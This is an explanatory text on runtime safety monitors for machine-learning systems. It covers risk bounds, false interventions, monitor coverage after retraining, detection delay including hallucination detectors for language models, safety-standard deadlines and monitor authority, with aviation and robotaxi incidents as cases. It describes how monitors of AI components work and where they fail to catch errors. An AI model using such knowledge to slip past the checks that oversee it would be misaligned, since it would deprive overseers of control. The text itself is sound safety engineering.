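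In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the computer controlling the fuel pumps could no longer send its commands. A separate device measured the low fuel level and generated a warning, but the flight warning computer was designed to ignore such warnings unless both fuel control computers had failed. The designers made one mistake about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy, and it affected both fuel control and the warning.

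Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should check the distribution of fuel between the tanks. This property comes from the aircraft's overall safety requirements, whereas the detailed requirements of a component may contain the mistake the monitor has to catch. Such a monitor would also have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

In this analysis, a badly chosen property doesn't count as an imperfection of the monitor, because a property can match the real danger on some demands and miss it on others. The mismatch therefore behaves like an ordinary failure rate. For example, the pedestrian rule of Yang and Wang worked on most scenarios but had nothing to check when the network labelled a pedestrian as a statue. Such gaps may occur on the same demands that are hardest for the network, so their probability can't simply be multiplied by pA.

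### The cost of unnecessary interventions

A monitor can also cause harm by acting on a false alarm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and took it as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as it was designed to do, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

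Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a second term for unnecessary interventions. In slightly simplified notation, the risk per hour is at most

c₁(M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂(M₂ + R × P₂)

The first part covers missed failures and the second covers unnecessary interventions:

- c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one missed failure and one unnecessary intervention.
- F is the rate at which the primary system fails dangerously, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching these failures.
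- R is the rate at which an imperfect monitor intervenes unnecessarily, and P₂ is the probability that it is imperfect in this respect.
- M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which shared equipment causes each kind of error.

Suppose the warehouse network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and a collision costs €50,000. Without a monitor, the expected loss is €50 an hour. With a P₁ of 0.01 and no shared equipment, missed failures cost at most €0.50 an hour. But dust and loose packaging stop the vehicle once every two hours. These stops are certain to happen, so P₂ is 1. If each one costs €20 in lost time, they add €10 an hour.

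The monitor is worthwhile, but unnecessary stops account for 95% of the remaining cost. If each of these stops cost €100, perhaps because it held up a production line, the total cost would be €50.50, slightly more than it would be without the monitor.

The primary system's low failure rate reduces the first term, for missed failures, but not the second, for unnecessary interventions, because the monitor alone decides when to intervene. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that a P₁ of 0.001 is enough for a useful reduction in missed failures. P₂ may have to be as low as 0.000001 unless unnecessary interventions do little harm or tests show that they are rare. A false fuel warning that leads pilots to run through a checklist does little harm, but a reset that blanks the displays during a stall is dangerous.

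### When a better network makes the monitor less useful

Companies often retrain their networks, which can change how much a monitor contributes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied this in the CARLA simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved five successive versions of a neural network during its training and paired each with the same monitor, which had no learned parts. The monitor had its own lidar, separate from the network's inputs. It estimated the speed of objects ahead from two successive scans and braked if the car was getting too close to them.

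Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first ran every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the scenarios that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of these crashes that it prevented. The table gives averages over the four traffic levels, calculated from the published results.

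| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

The monitor made every version safer. Without it, version 5 crashed 31% less often than version 2. With it, version 5 crashed about 13% more often than version 2, because the monitor's coverage had fallen from 75% to 58%. An engineer who assumed coverage would stay at 75% would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5 with the monitor, but the actual rate was 0.174.

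For example, suppose the warehouse network fails 100 times a year, 90 times on low pallets that the scanner catches and 10 times on overhanging loads that it misses. After more training, the network fails on only 10 low pallets but still fails on 10 overhanging loads. Coverage has dropped from 90% to 50%, but the vehicle is no less safe, because it still has 10 collisions a year. It becomes less safe only if the failures that the scanner misses become more common. If the retrained network instead fails on 5 low pallets and 15 overhanging loads, it fails a fifth as often as the original but causes 15 collisions a year instead of 10.

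Falling coverage is therefore not a problem in itself and may even be a sign of progress. In the simulation, however, crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent became more frequent between versions 2 and 5.

Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that this can happen. Their car crashed every few kilometres at best, all five versions came from one course of training, and the simulation left out crashes that the monitor itself might cause. Between versions 1 and 5, training also made the car safer both with and without the monitor. Still, the result is enough to rule out the common shortcut of testing the monitor once and reusing the measured coverage for every later version of the network. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the network and monitor together after each change.

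The Littlewood–Rushby bound doesn't have this weakness. A perfect monitor catches every failure whatever the network does, and the bound assumes that an imperfect one catches none. After retraining, engineers have to estimate pA again, but pB stays the same. The simulated monitor can't benefit from this because it was certainly imperfect. It missed, on average, at least a quarter of the crashes with every version of the network.

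### Should a monitor have learned parts?

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), that AI systems need monitors built by conventional engineering. They hold that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. Because they consider this infeasible for machine learning, they propose trusting the learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with several layers of simpler systems, some of which engineers can analyse thoroughly.

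*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) covers systems with different amounts of AI. It recommends treating the learned component as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs. The paper argues that testing the component isn't enough, because engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails. It considers making the AI itself trustworthy very difficult and unlikely to produce convincing evidence of safety.

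The experiments in this section support part of their case. Separately written programs shared faults even when their programmers had never met, and a second learned system could easily share the faults of the first. A simple check of a different property is less likely to share those faults, and it is the only kind of monitor that anyone can plausibly claim is perfect.

But simple rules can't express many hazards. For example, no rule about distances can detect that a vehicle has misread a hand signal. A perfect monitor of a narrow property may therefore leave more risk than an imperfect monitor of a broad one. In the earlier example, the scanner left a risk of about 0.0041 because it couldn't detect overhanging loads. A learned monitor that caught 90% of all the network's dangerous failures would leave a risk of 0.001.

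Bloomfield and Rushby partly accept this, acknowledging that perception is difficult without AI, so a monitor of perception may need AI too. They ask for such monitors to differ from the primary system and to be demonstrably more reliable. The second condition is demanding, because if a monitor recognises pedestrians much better than the primary system does, developers would have good reason to make it the primary system.

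A vehicle can have both kinds of monitor. If the scanner covers the solid objects in its zone, and the learned monitor catches 90% of the failures with overhanging loads, the remaining risk in the example is about 0.0005. The learned monitor should be able to add a stop but never cancel one of the scanner's. Its mistakes can then cause unnecessary stops but can't weaken the scanner's protection. The engineers would have to measure the 90% figure again after every retraining, because it applies only to the version of the network they tested.

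## How fast must the monitor be?

A monitor is fast enough if its response takes effect within the time budget, which runs from the onset of the failure to the last moment when a response can still prevent the harm. An early warning, like those the probes gave on some language models, adds time before the onset. Without a warning, all the time for a response has to come from a margin that engineers have set aside, such as a lower speed or a greater distance.

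Suppose the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second, and the network first mistakes the glossy pallet for floor from 8 metres away. To stop with a little room to spare, the vehicle must be braking by the time the pallet is 1.2 metres away, so a monitor has at most 3.4 seconds to detect the error and start the braking. The scanner can't use most of that time, because it reacts only once the pallet enters its zone. If the zone reaches 1.8 metres ahead, the scanner has 0.3 seconds to start the braking.

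### Stopping distance

A stop has several stages, and the vehicle keeps moving during all of them. The times in this table are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next scan | up to 0.10 s | 0.20 m |
| Processing the scan | 0.04 s | 0.08 m |
| Confirming the result with more scans | none | none |
| Sending the signal to the brakes | 0.01 s | 0.02 m |
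| Brakes taking hold | 0.15 s | 0.30 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 1.00 s | 1.00 m |

The first row gives the longest possible wait, because the pallet may enter the zone just after a scan. The distance the vehicle needs follows the same formula as for the car with Perception Simplex, with an added margin m for errors in measurement:

d = vT + v²/(2a) + m

T is the total reaction time before the brakes take hold, and v and a are again the speed and deceleration. With v = 2 m/s, T = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s² and m = 0.2 m, the distance is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.8 metres.

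Sometimes the scanner can't see that far. If a rack hides the pallet until it is 1.2 metres away, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second covers 0.6 metres before it starts braking and hits the pallet at about 1.3 metres per second. Braking late still makes the collision less severe, but the vehicle has to approach more slowly to avoid it. Setting d to 1.2 metres and solving for v gives a highest safe speed of about 1.49 metres per second.

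At that speed, a 100-metre aisle takes 67 seconds instead of 50. The vehicle loses this time on every trip, whether or not the network fails, because no one can predict which trip will need the margin. Engineers could raise the limit to about 1.7 metres per second either by halving the reaction time or, if the load stays in place under harder braking, by fitting brakes that are 50% stronger.

### Waiting for confirmation

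The vehicle in the table brakes after a hit in a single scan, so dust can trigger it. Suppose the scanner takes ten scans per second and dust produces a false hit in 5% of scans when the zone is empty. Requiring several hits in a row reduces false alarms, but each extra scan adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time.

| Hits in a row before braking | Average time between false alarms | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
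|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 1.8 m |
| 2 | 42 seconds | 2.0 m |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 2.2 m |
| 4 | 4.7 hours | 2.4 m |

Waiting for two more scans lengthens the required distance from 1.8 to 2.2 metres and makes false alarms about 400 times rarer. That reduction in false alarms depends on a false hit in one scan not making another more likely in the next. A cloud of dust that stays in front of the scanner for half a second can produce five hits in a row, and the extra scans then do much less to prevent false alarms.

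A rule that counts consecutive hits also starts again from zero after one missed scan, however many hits came before it. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps some of that evidence. After each reading, it updates a running score S:

S = max(0, previous S + ln(p₁/p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of the reading if the failure has begun, and p₀ is its probability if it hasn't. Readings that suggest a failure raise the score, and other readings lower it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

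Suppose a real obstacle produces a hit in 90% of scans. A hit then adds ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and an empty scan subtracts 2.25. With a threshold of 8, three hits in a row set off the alarm. Here is what happens if the scanner misses the pallet once:

| Scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | hit | hit | empty | hit | hit |
| Score | 2.89 | 5.78 | 3.53 | 6.42 | 9.31 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at the fifth scan, when a rule that requires three hits in a row would still need a sixth scan. But CUSUM also raises slightly more false alarms.

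No test can avoid the trade between false alarms and delay altogether. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved a lower bound on the delay, which for rare false alarms is approximately

delay ≥ ln(γ)/D

where γ is the average number of readings between false alarms. D is the average amount that one reading after the onset adds to the evidence, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The delay here is an average, for the least favourable history of readings before the onset. CUSUM comes close to the bound when it uses the correct probabilities.

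For the dusty scanner, D is 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25, or about 2.4. If the operator accepts one false alarm per hour, γ is 36,000 and the bound is 4.4 scans. For one per day, the bound is 5.8 scans. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms 24 times rarer adds only about 1.3 scans, or 27 centimetres of travel at 2 metres per second. A better sensor would help more. If dust caused false hits in only 0.5% of scans, the bound for one false alarm per day would fall to about 3.1 scans.

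### How quickly can a detector notice a hallucination?

The same theory applies to language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses it to study how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement) and the alarm. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated parts. The test set had 2,700 answers, and 943 of them contained at least one hallucination.

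For every token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the probability that the language model assigned to it. Itkin estimated that these measurements provide about 3.5 units of evidence per hallucinated token, so D is about 3.5. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, γ is 100, and the lowest possible average delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

Real detectors were much slower, as the table shows for the same false-alarm rate. The delays cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught.

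| Detector | Average delay | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Neural network with memory, plus CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector took about nine times as long as the theoretical minimum and missed three-quarters of the onsets. When Itkin counted every miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. A version of CUSUM that used no trained network and assumed each measurement follows a bell curve took about 41 tokens even for the onsets it caught.

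Most of the gap comes from the detector compressing 33 measurements into one score. The fastest detector's score carries only 0.78 units of evidence per token, which alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because successive scores are strongly correlated, which the simple formula doesn't account for. Itkin tried adding another source of evidence and changing the training objective, but neither made the detector noticeably faster.

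The minimum of 1.3 tokens is a rough estimate. Another way of estimating D gives 1.6 tokens, and the calculation is optimistic because it treats successive tokens as independent. The study also used a single collection of answers. But these uncertainties are small compared with the difference between the minimum and the measured delays.

Even 11.5 tokens is slow, because the average hallucinated passage in the data lasts only about 11. A false-alarm rate of 1% per token is high for answers that average about 120 tokens. If false alarms were independent, about 70% of the answers without hallucinations would contain at least one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% of those answers would require a rate per token about a hundred times lower. The theoretical minimum delay would only double, to about 2.7 tokens, but a real detector would probably miss even more hallucinations.

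For text, the margin can be a delay before the output is shown to the reader. If the system shows each token only after the model has produced the next 20, a detector that needs 12 tokens to recognize a faulty passage can still block it before the reader sees its start. The delay applies to every reader, just as a lower speed lengthens every trip through the warehouse.

### Worst-case reaction time

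The vehicle has to stop in time every time, so T must be the longest reaction time, not the average. Suppose the scanner's software normally takes 0.04 seconds to process a scan, but once in 10,000 scans it takes 0.5 seconds because the processor is busy with another task. The average barely changes, but during the slow scan the vehicle travels 0.92 metres farther before it brakes, and 1.8 metres is no longer enough.

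Scans may also take longest to process in a crowded aisle, where the vehicle is most likely to need its brakes, because a program that groups laser points into obstacles has more work there.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, measured this for a Simplex monitor on a delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicted where the proposed command would take the robot and checked whether at least one simple fallback controller could still bring it back.

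Over 81,749 of these checks, the monitor took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The slowest check took less than a tenth of the 50 milliseconds available. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot moves about 6 millimetres during the slowest check.

A check may take longer in use than any check did in testing. At 20 checks per second, the 81,749 checks in the test cover about 68 minutes of one robot's operation, and a fleet of 100 robots would run that many in under a minute. If the checks are independent, the data can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that each robot has two or three slower checks per hour, and they don't show how slow those would be. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the difference between the average and worst-case times.

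An engineer can also limit the worst case with a watchdog timer that brakes the vehicle if the monitor hasn't delivered a result by a fixed deadline. A slow calculation then causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision.

On the delivery robot, computing time mattered much less than delays in the rest of the machine. In a simulation that used the same simplified equations as the safety analysis, predicting one 50-millisecond step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path. A more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, required ten steps. On the real robot, even ten steps allowed three violations when the monitor could switch between two fallbacks. With only one step, the robot strayed more than 11 metres from its path in one test. Fifteen steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within 0.7 metres in every test.

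The monitor therefore had to act much earlier than the equations suggested, although its own calculations took almost no time. To find T, engineers have to measure the whole chain on the real machine, from the event in front of the sensor to the force at the wheels. Each combination of settings was tested with only 1 to 28 interventions, so 15 steps may not be enough in every situation either.

### Deadlines in safety standards

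Safety standards for vehicles, industrial plants and machinery all set time limits of this kind, but the limits start at different moments and have different names.

For road vehicles, the deadline is the *fault-tolerant time interval*. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the standard ISO 26262 defines it as the shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. If a steering fault could push a car out of its lane after 0.8 seconds at the earliest, and the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect the fault, 0.6 seconds remain to make the car safe. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* names the parts of this process, such as the fault-detection time interval and the fault-handling time interval.

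Applying the definition requires judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that engineers must determine the interval and divide it among the system's parts with very little guidance from the standard. The 2024 paper adds that engineers usually know when a fault occurred but decide subjectively when the hazardous event begins. In the steering example, they could choose the moment the car crosses the lane marking or the moment it gets too close to another vehicle.

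With a neural network, the start of the interval is unclear too. When the warehouse network misreads the pallet, no part has broken, and the weakness that caused the error may have been there since training. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the guidelines to the standard, covers malfunctions but not the system's nominal performance, so it is debatable whether such an error counts as a fault. For a monitor, the practical choice is to measure the interval from the first wrong output.

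EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines process safety time, a measure used in industrial plants, as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. Suppose a learned controller leaves a tank's inlet valve open and the level rises by 2 centimetres per minute. If the rim is 60 centimetres above the starting level, the process safety time is 30 minutes.

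A float switch 10 centimetres below the rim has only the last 5 minutes of this time to close a second valve. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining industry magazine, likewise measures the available response time from when the process reaches the trip point. On a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, a speaker who is helping to revise a standard for such systems said that process safety time is only partially helpful for setting response times. The revision introduces another term, maximum equipment response time, to tie the requirement more closely to the equipment.

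Equipment also slows down as it ages. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, gives the example of a valve in a process that leaves deposits, and advises engineers to make sure the response still meets the deadline at the end of the equipment's service period. Suppose the tank's second valve closes in 90 seconds when new and becomes 9 seconds slower each year. After ten years it takes 180 seconds, which is still within the 5 minutes. *Interlock System Response Time*, a page on the Instrumentation Tools engineering forum, gives a stricter rule of thumb that allows only half of the available time, because estimates of that time are uncertain. The valve would no longer satisfy that rule, which would allow it 150 seconds.

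For machinery, the deadline takes the form of a distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, specifies how far a protective device must be from the danger so that a person can't reach it before the machine is safe. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula as

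S = K × T + D_DS + Z

- K is the speed at which the person approaches, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm.
- T is the overall response time. Unlike T in the stopping-distance formula above, it includes the time the machine takes to stop.
- D_DS is how far a hand or other body part can get past the device before the device reacts.
- Z covers measurement errors, weakening brakes and similar effects.

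Suppose a robot arm stops 0.2 seconds after a person's hand breaks a light beam, D_DS is 0.1 metres and Z is 0.05 metres. With K at 2 metres per second, S is 0.55 metres. Because this is more than 0.5 metres, engineers may recalculate with the walking speed. That gives 0.47 metres, which they must round up to 0.5 metres.

The current edition also covers machines that move towards the person, and its formula adds a distance for the machine's own movement. For the warehouse vehicle, T is 0.3 seconds of reaction plus 1 second of braking, and the vehicle travels 1.6 metres in that time. A person walking towards it covers another 2.08 metres. With the same 0.2-metre margin and nothing added for reach, the separation is almost 3.9 metres, more than twice the 1.8 metres for a stationary pallet. Some types of machine have their own standard, which takes precedence over this general one.

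According to Pilz, engineers measuring T on a new machine use the highest of ten results. This is better than using an average, but if all measurements follow the same distribution, the next one has a one-in-eleven chance of being higher. The standard's definition of T therefore typically includes an allowance for tolerances. ISO's speeds also exclude running, jumping and falling. If the required distance doesn't fit the site, the engineers have to change the safeguard or the machine.

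### Checks before an irreversible action

Some actions happen too fast for a monitor to stop once they have started, and they cannot be undone. A robot that cuts the wrong cable, for example, severs it in a fraction of a second. The monitor has to check such actions before they begin.

An airbag, for example, can't be pulled back if it inflates by mistake. ISO describes a design with two independent accelerometers, mounted in different orientations, and two independent firing circuits. The airbag inflates only if both circuits close. This prevents a single faulty sensor from setting it off, but it also means the airbag won't inflate in a crash if either circuit fails to close. If each circuit fails to close in one out of 1,000 crashes, the airbag fails to inflate in up to two out of 1,000.

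*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes a similar check for every physical action that an AI model suggests. Before the machine moves, a separate layer approves, changes or blocks the action, switches to a fallback, or asks a person. In one example, a warehouse robot is about to drive towards a pallet at 1.2 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop. Something blocks part of its view, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The layer should refuse the command or reduce the speed, and by the same formula about 1.04 m/s would be acceptable.

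Like any monitor, this layer depends on its measurements, and an outdated map could lead it to approve the unsafe command. The paper is a literature review, not a test of a working system. Its author heads STATE16, a company in this field.

Engineers can sometimes give a monitor time to act by dividing an irreversible action into steps. The cutting robot could first close its jaws loosely around the cable and wait while a separate sensor checks whether the cable carries current. The blade would receive power only after that check. The pause makes every cut take longer, but the robot can still let go of the cable at any point before the blade moves.

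The situation can also change between the check and the harm. Suppose a scanner confirms that nobody is underneath, and a robot then drops a sack onto a pallet from a height of 2 metres. The sack falls for about 0.64 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover a metre. The scanner therefore has to check at least a metre beyond the landing spot in every direction, and farther if the gripper is slow to open.

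## When should the monitor report, and when should it act?

A monitor should act on its own when a person would respond too late and the action is likely to do less harm than the failure. Otherwise it should report what it measured and leave the decision to someone with more information. Choosing between the two is hard partly because an alarm seems to convey more than the monitor has measured.

### What a monitor can report

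The warehouse scanner can truthfully report which condition was violated, when, and by how much. For example, it could report that at 14:02:07 an object was 1.6 metres ahead, 0.2 metres inside the zone. It can't report the cause, because the same reading could come from the network mistaking a pallet for floor, a person stepping out from behind a rack while the network was working perfectly, or a cloud of dust. Engineers can often find the cause later from the camera images, which the scanner doesn't have.

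Any cause a monitor reports is a guess, and responding to the wrong cause can do harm, as when a reset blanked the pilots' displays on American Airlines Flight 903.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists what engineers should specify for every condition they monitor. For the scanner, the list could look like this:

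- The assumption is that the floor ahead is clear for as far as the vehicle needs to stop.
- The signal is the laser distance, which the scanner updates ten times a second.
- The threshold is 1.8 metres.
- The response is to brake, and the brakes must take hold within 0.3 seconds.
- The shift supervisor has the authority to confirm that the way is clear and restart the vehicle.

The absence of an alarm means only that the scanner detected no violation of a monitored condition. The vehicle could still be heading for an overhanging load or the wrong shelf. A scanner that has lost power doesn't raise alarms either, so the scanner needs a heartbeat signal to show that it is working.

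### Levels of authority

The table compares the six things a monitor may be allowed to do.

| Authority | Evidence needed | Time needed | Harm done by a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Any violation or near miss, even a doubtful one | None, because nobody has to respond yet | Storage and the time of whoever reads the log |
| Alert a person | Enough that most alerts deserve attention | Seconds to minutes | Distraction, and people who learn to ignore alerts |
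| Block an action | A proposed action that breaks a rule | The check must finish before the action starts | A delay, or worse if the action was urgent |
| Limit an action | Signs that the safety margin is shrinking | Enough for the lower limit to take effect | Slower work |
| Hand over to a fallback | A state close to the edge of what the fallback can recover | Enough for the fallback to regain control | A sudden change of control, and a fallback that does the task less well |
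| Stop | Little if stopping is harmless, a lot if it is dangerous | The full stopping time | Anything from a short delay to a serious accident |

The levels don't form a simple scale from mild to severe. Stopping delays the warehouse vehicle by a few seconds, whereas blocking a sudden swerve could cause the collision that the swerve would have avoided.

A monitor can have several levels of authority and use them in turn. The warehouse scanner could have a second, larger zone in which detecting an object only slows the vehicle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the possible harm. A robot that is slightly unsure of an object's position might slow down and look again, while one that has lost a critical sensor may need its fallback at once.

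Recording is useful even when no single event calls for action. If the scanner stopped the vehicle twice last week and 15 times this week, the network may be getting worse, or there may be more dust on the floor. Either is worth investigating before a collision.

### When an alert comes too late

A person who receives an alert has to notice it, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. Once the pallet is inside the scanner's zone, only 0.3 seconds remain for all of this, so an alert would be useless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes people as too slow for many events that involve contact, balance or collisions. It recommends relying on people for ambiguous situations, permissions and the choice of how to recover, when there is enough time. An operator who has five minutes before a tank overflows may well be able to close a valve.

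Even then, the alert must contain enough information to act on. According to the survey, a person taking over needs to know the machine's current state, task and limitations, the hazard, the available actions and the time left.

The fatal pedestrian crash mentioned earlier, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, shows what can happen when a design relies on an alert. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit a person pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

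The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second.

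The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing a second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking whether operators were paying attention.

Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h. If the brakes had delivered the software's maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. This simple calculation ignores the time that brakes need to take hold, but it shows that even a late response can greatly reduce the impact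 speed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when this could only make a collision less severe.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, with its own radar and camera, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands.

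Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The result is probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors. It is still a strong reason to solve the two technical problems instead of switching the second system off. For the brakes, engineers could make the car apply the stronger of the two braking commands, although every false alarm from either system would then slow the car.

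### Strong authority based on one sensor

Unlike Uber's software, which had too little authority to brake, a system called MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had too much authority for the evidence it used. MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. It resembled a monitor with the authority to act, because it applied a fixed rule to a measurement and moved the controls, although it contained no AI and didn't monitor any.

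In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found several causes, including flaws in the design and certification of MCAS, a misaligned sensor, and gaps in pilots' training and reporting. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the finding that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that this sensor was an improperly calibrated replacement.

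Five months later, a similar malfunction caused a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people and led to the grounding of all 737 MAX aircraft (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

The design relied on the pilots to correct MCAS if it acted wrongly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. MCAS also activated repeatedly, and the investigators concluded that, given these activations, the assumptions about how pilots would respond were incorrect.

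Engineers can limit the danger of an aircraft monitor acting on a false alarm in two ways. First, the monitor can compare two sensors and leave the controls alone if they disagree, even if it can't determine which reading is wrong. Second, engineers can limit how far and how often the monitor may move the controls. One small movement leaves the pilots with one small error to correct, but errors from repeated movements may build up faster than the pilots can understand them.

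Either limit can also stop the monitor from acting when the danger is real. That risk was worth accepting for MCAS, because acting on a false reading could destroy the aircraft.

### A fallback that made the accident worse

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator.

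Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a part of its software that selected whether the car should pull over or stay still after a collision, based on details such as the impact's location and apparent severity. The software wrongly classified the collision with the pedestrian as a side impact, so it selected pulling over.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the published timelines. The main events after the impact were:

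| Time after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip makes the software end the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

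The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so the remote staff had no chance to keep it there. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help and shouldn't move until it's clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. He suggests that Cruise's design may partly have been a response to public criticism of its cars for blocking traffic in earlier incidents.

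A simple measurement ended the dragging. The software detected that the wheels weren't moving the car as expected, though it never recognised that a person was trapped. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The response was still slow, as Koopman notes that the so-called immediate stop was gradual and took three seconds.

Moving the car by mistake can cause injuries that can't be undone, while keeping it still by mistake blocks a lane until someone moves it. With so little known about what was under the car, staying still was the better default on a city street.

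Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. Koopman's account relies on reports Cruise commissioned, and he recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible.

### Systems with no simple safe state

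Cruise's car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term is misleading. SAE J3016, the standard that defines it, uses it to mean a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal. The standard also states that safety is outside its scope.

In fast traffic, stopping can cause a collision. If a car brakes hard at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h) and another car is one second behind it, the gap between them is 30 metres. If the second driver needs 1.5 seconds to start braking, the second car travels 45 metres in that time, so the cars will collide even if both can brake equally hard. Slowing down gently would give the second driver time to react, but the first car could then hit an obstacle close ahead.

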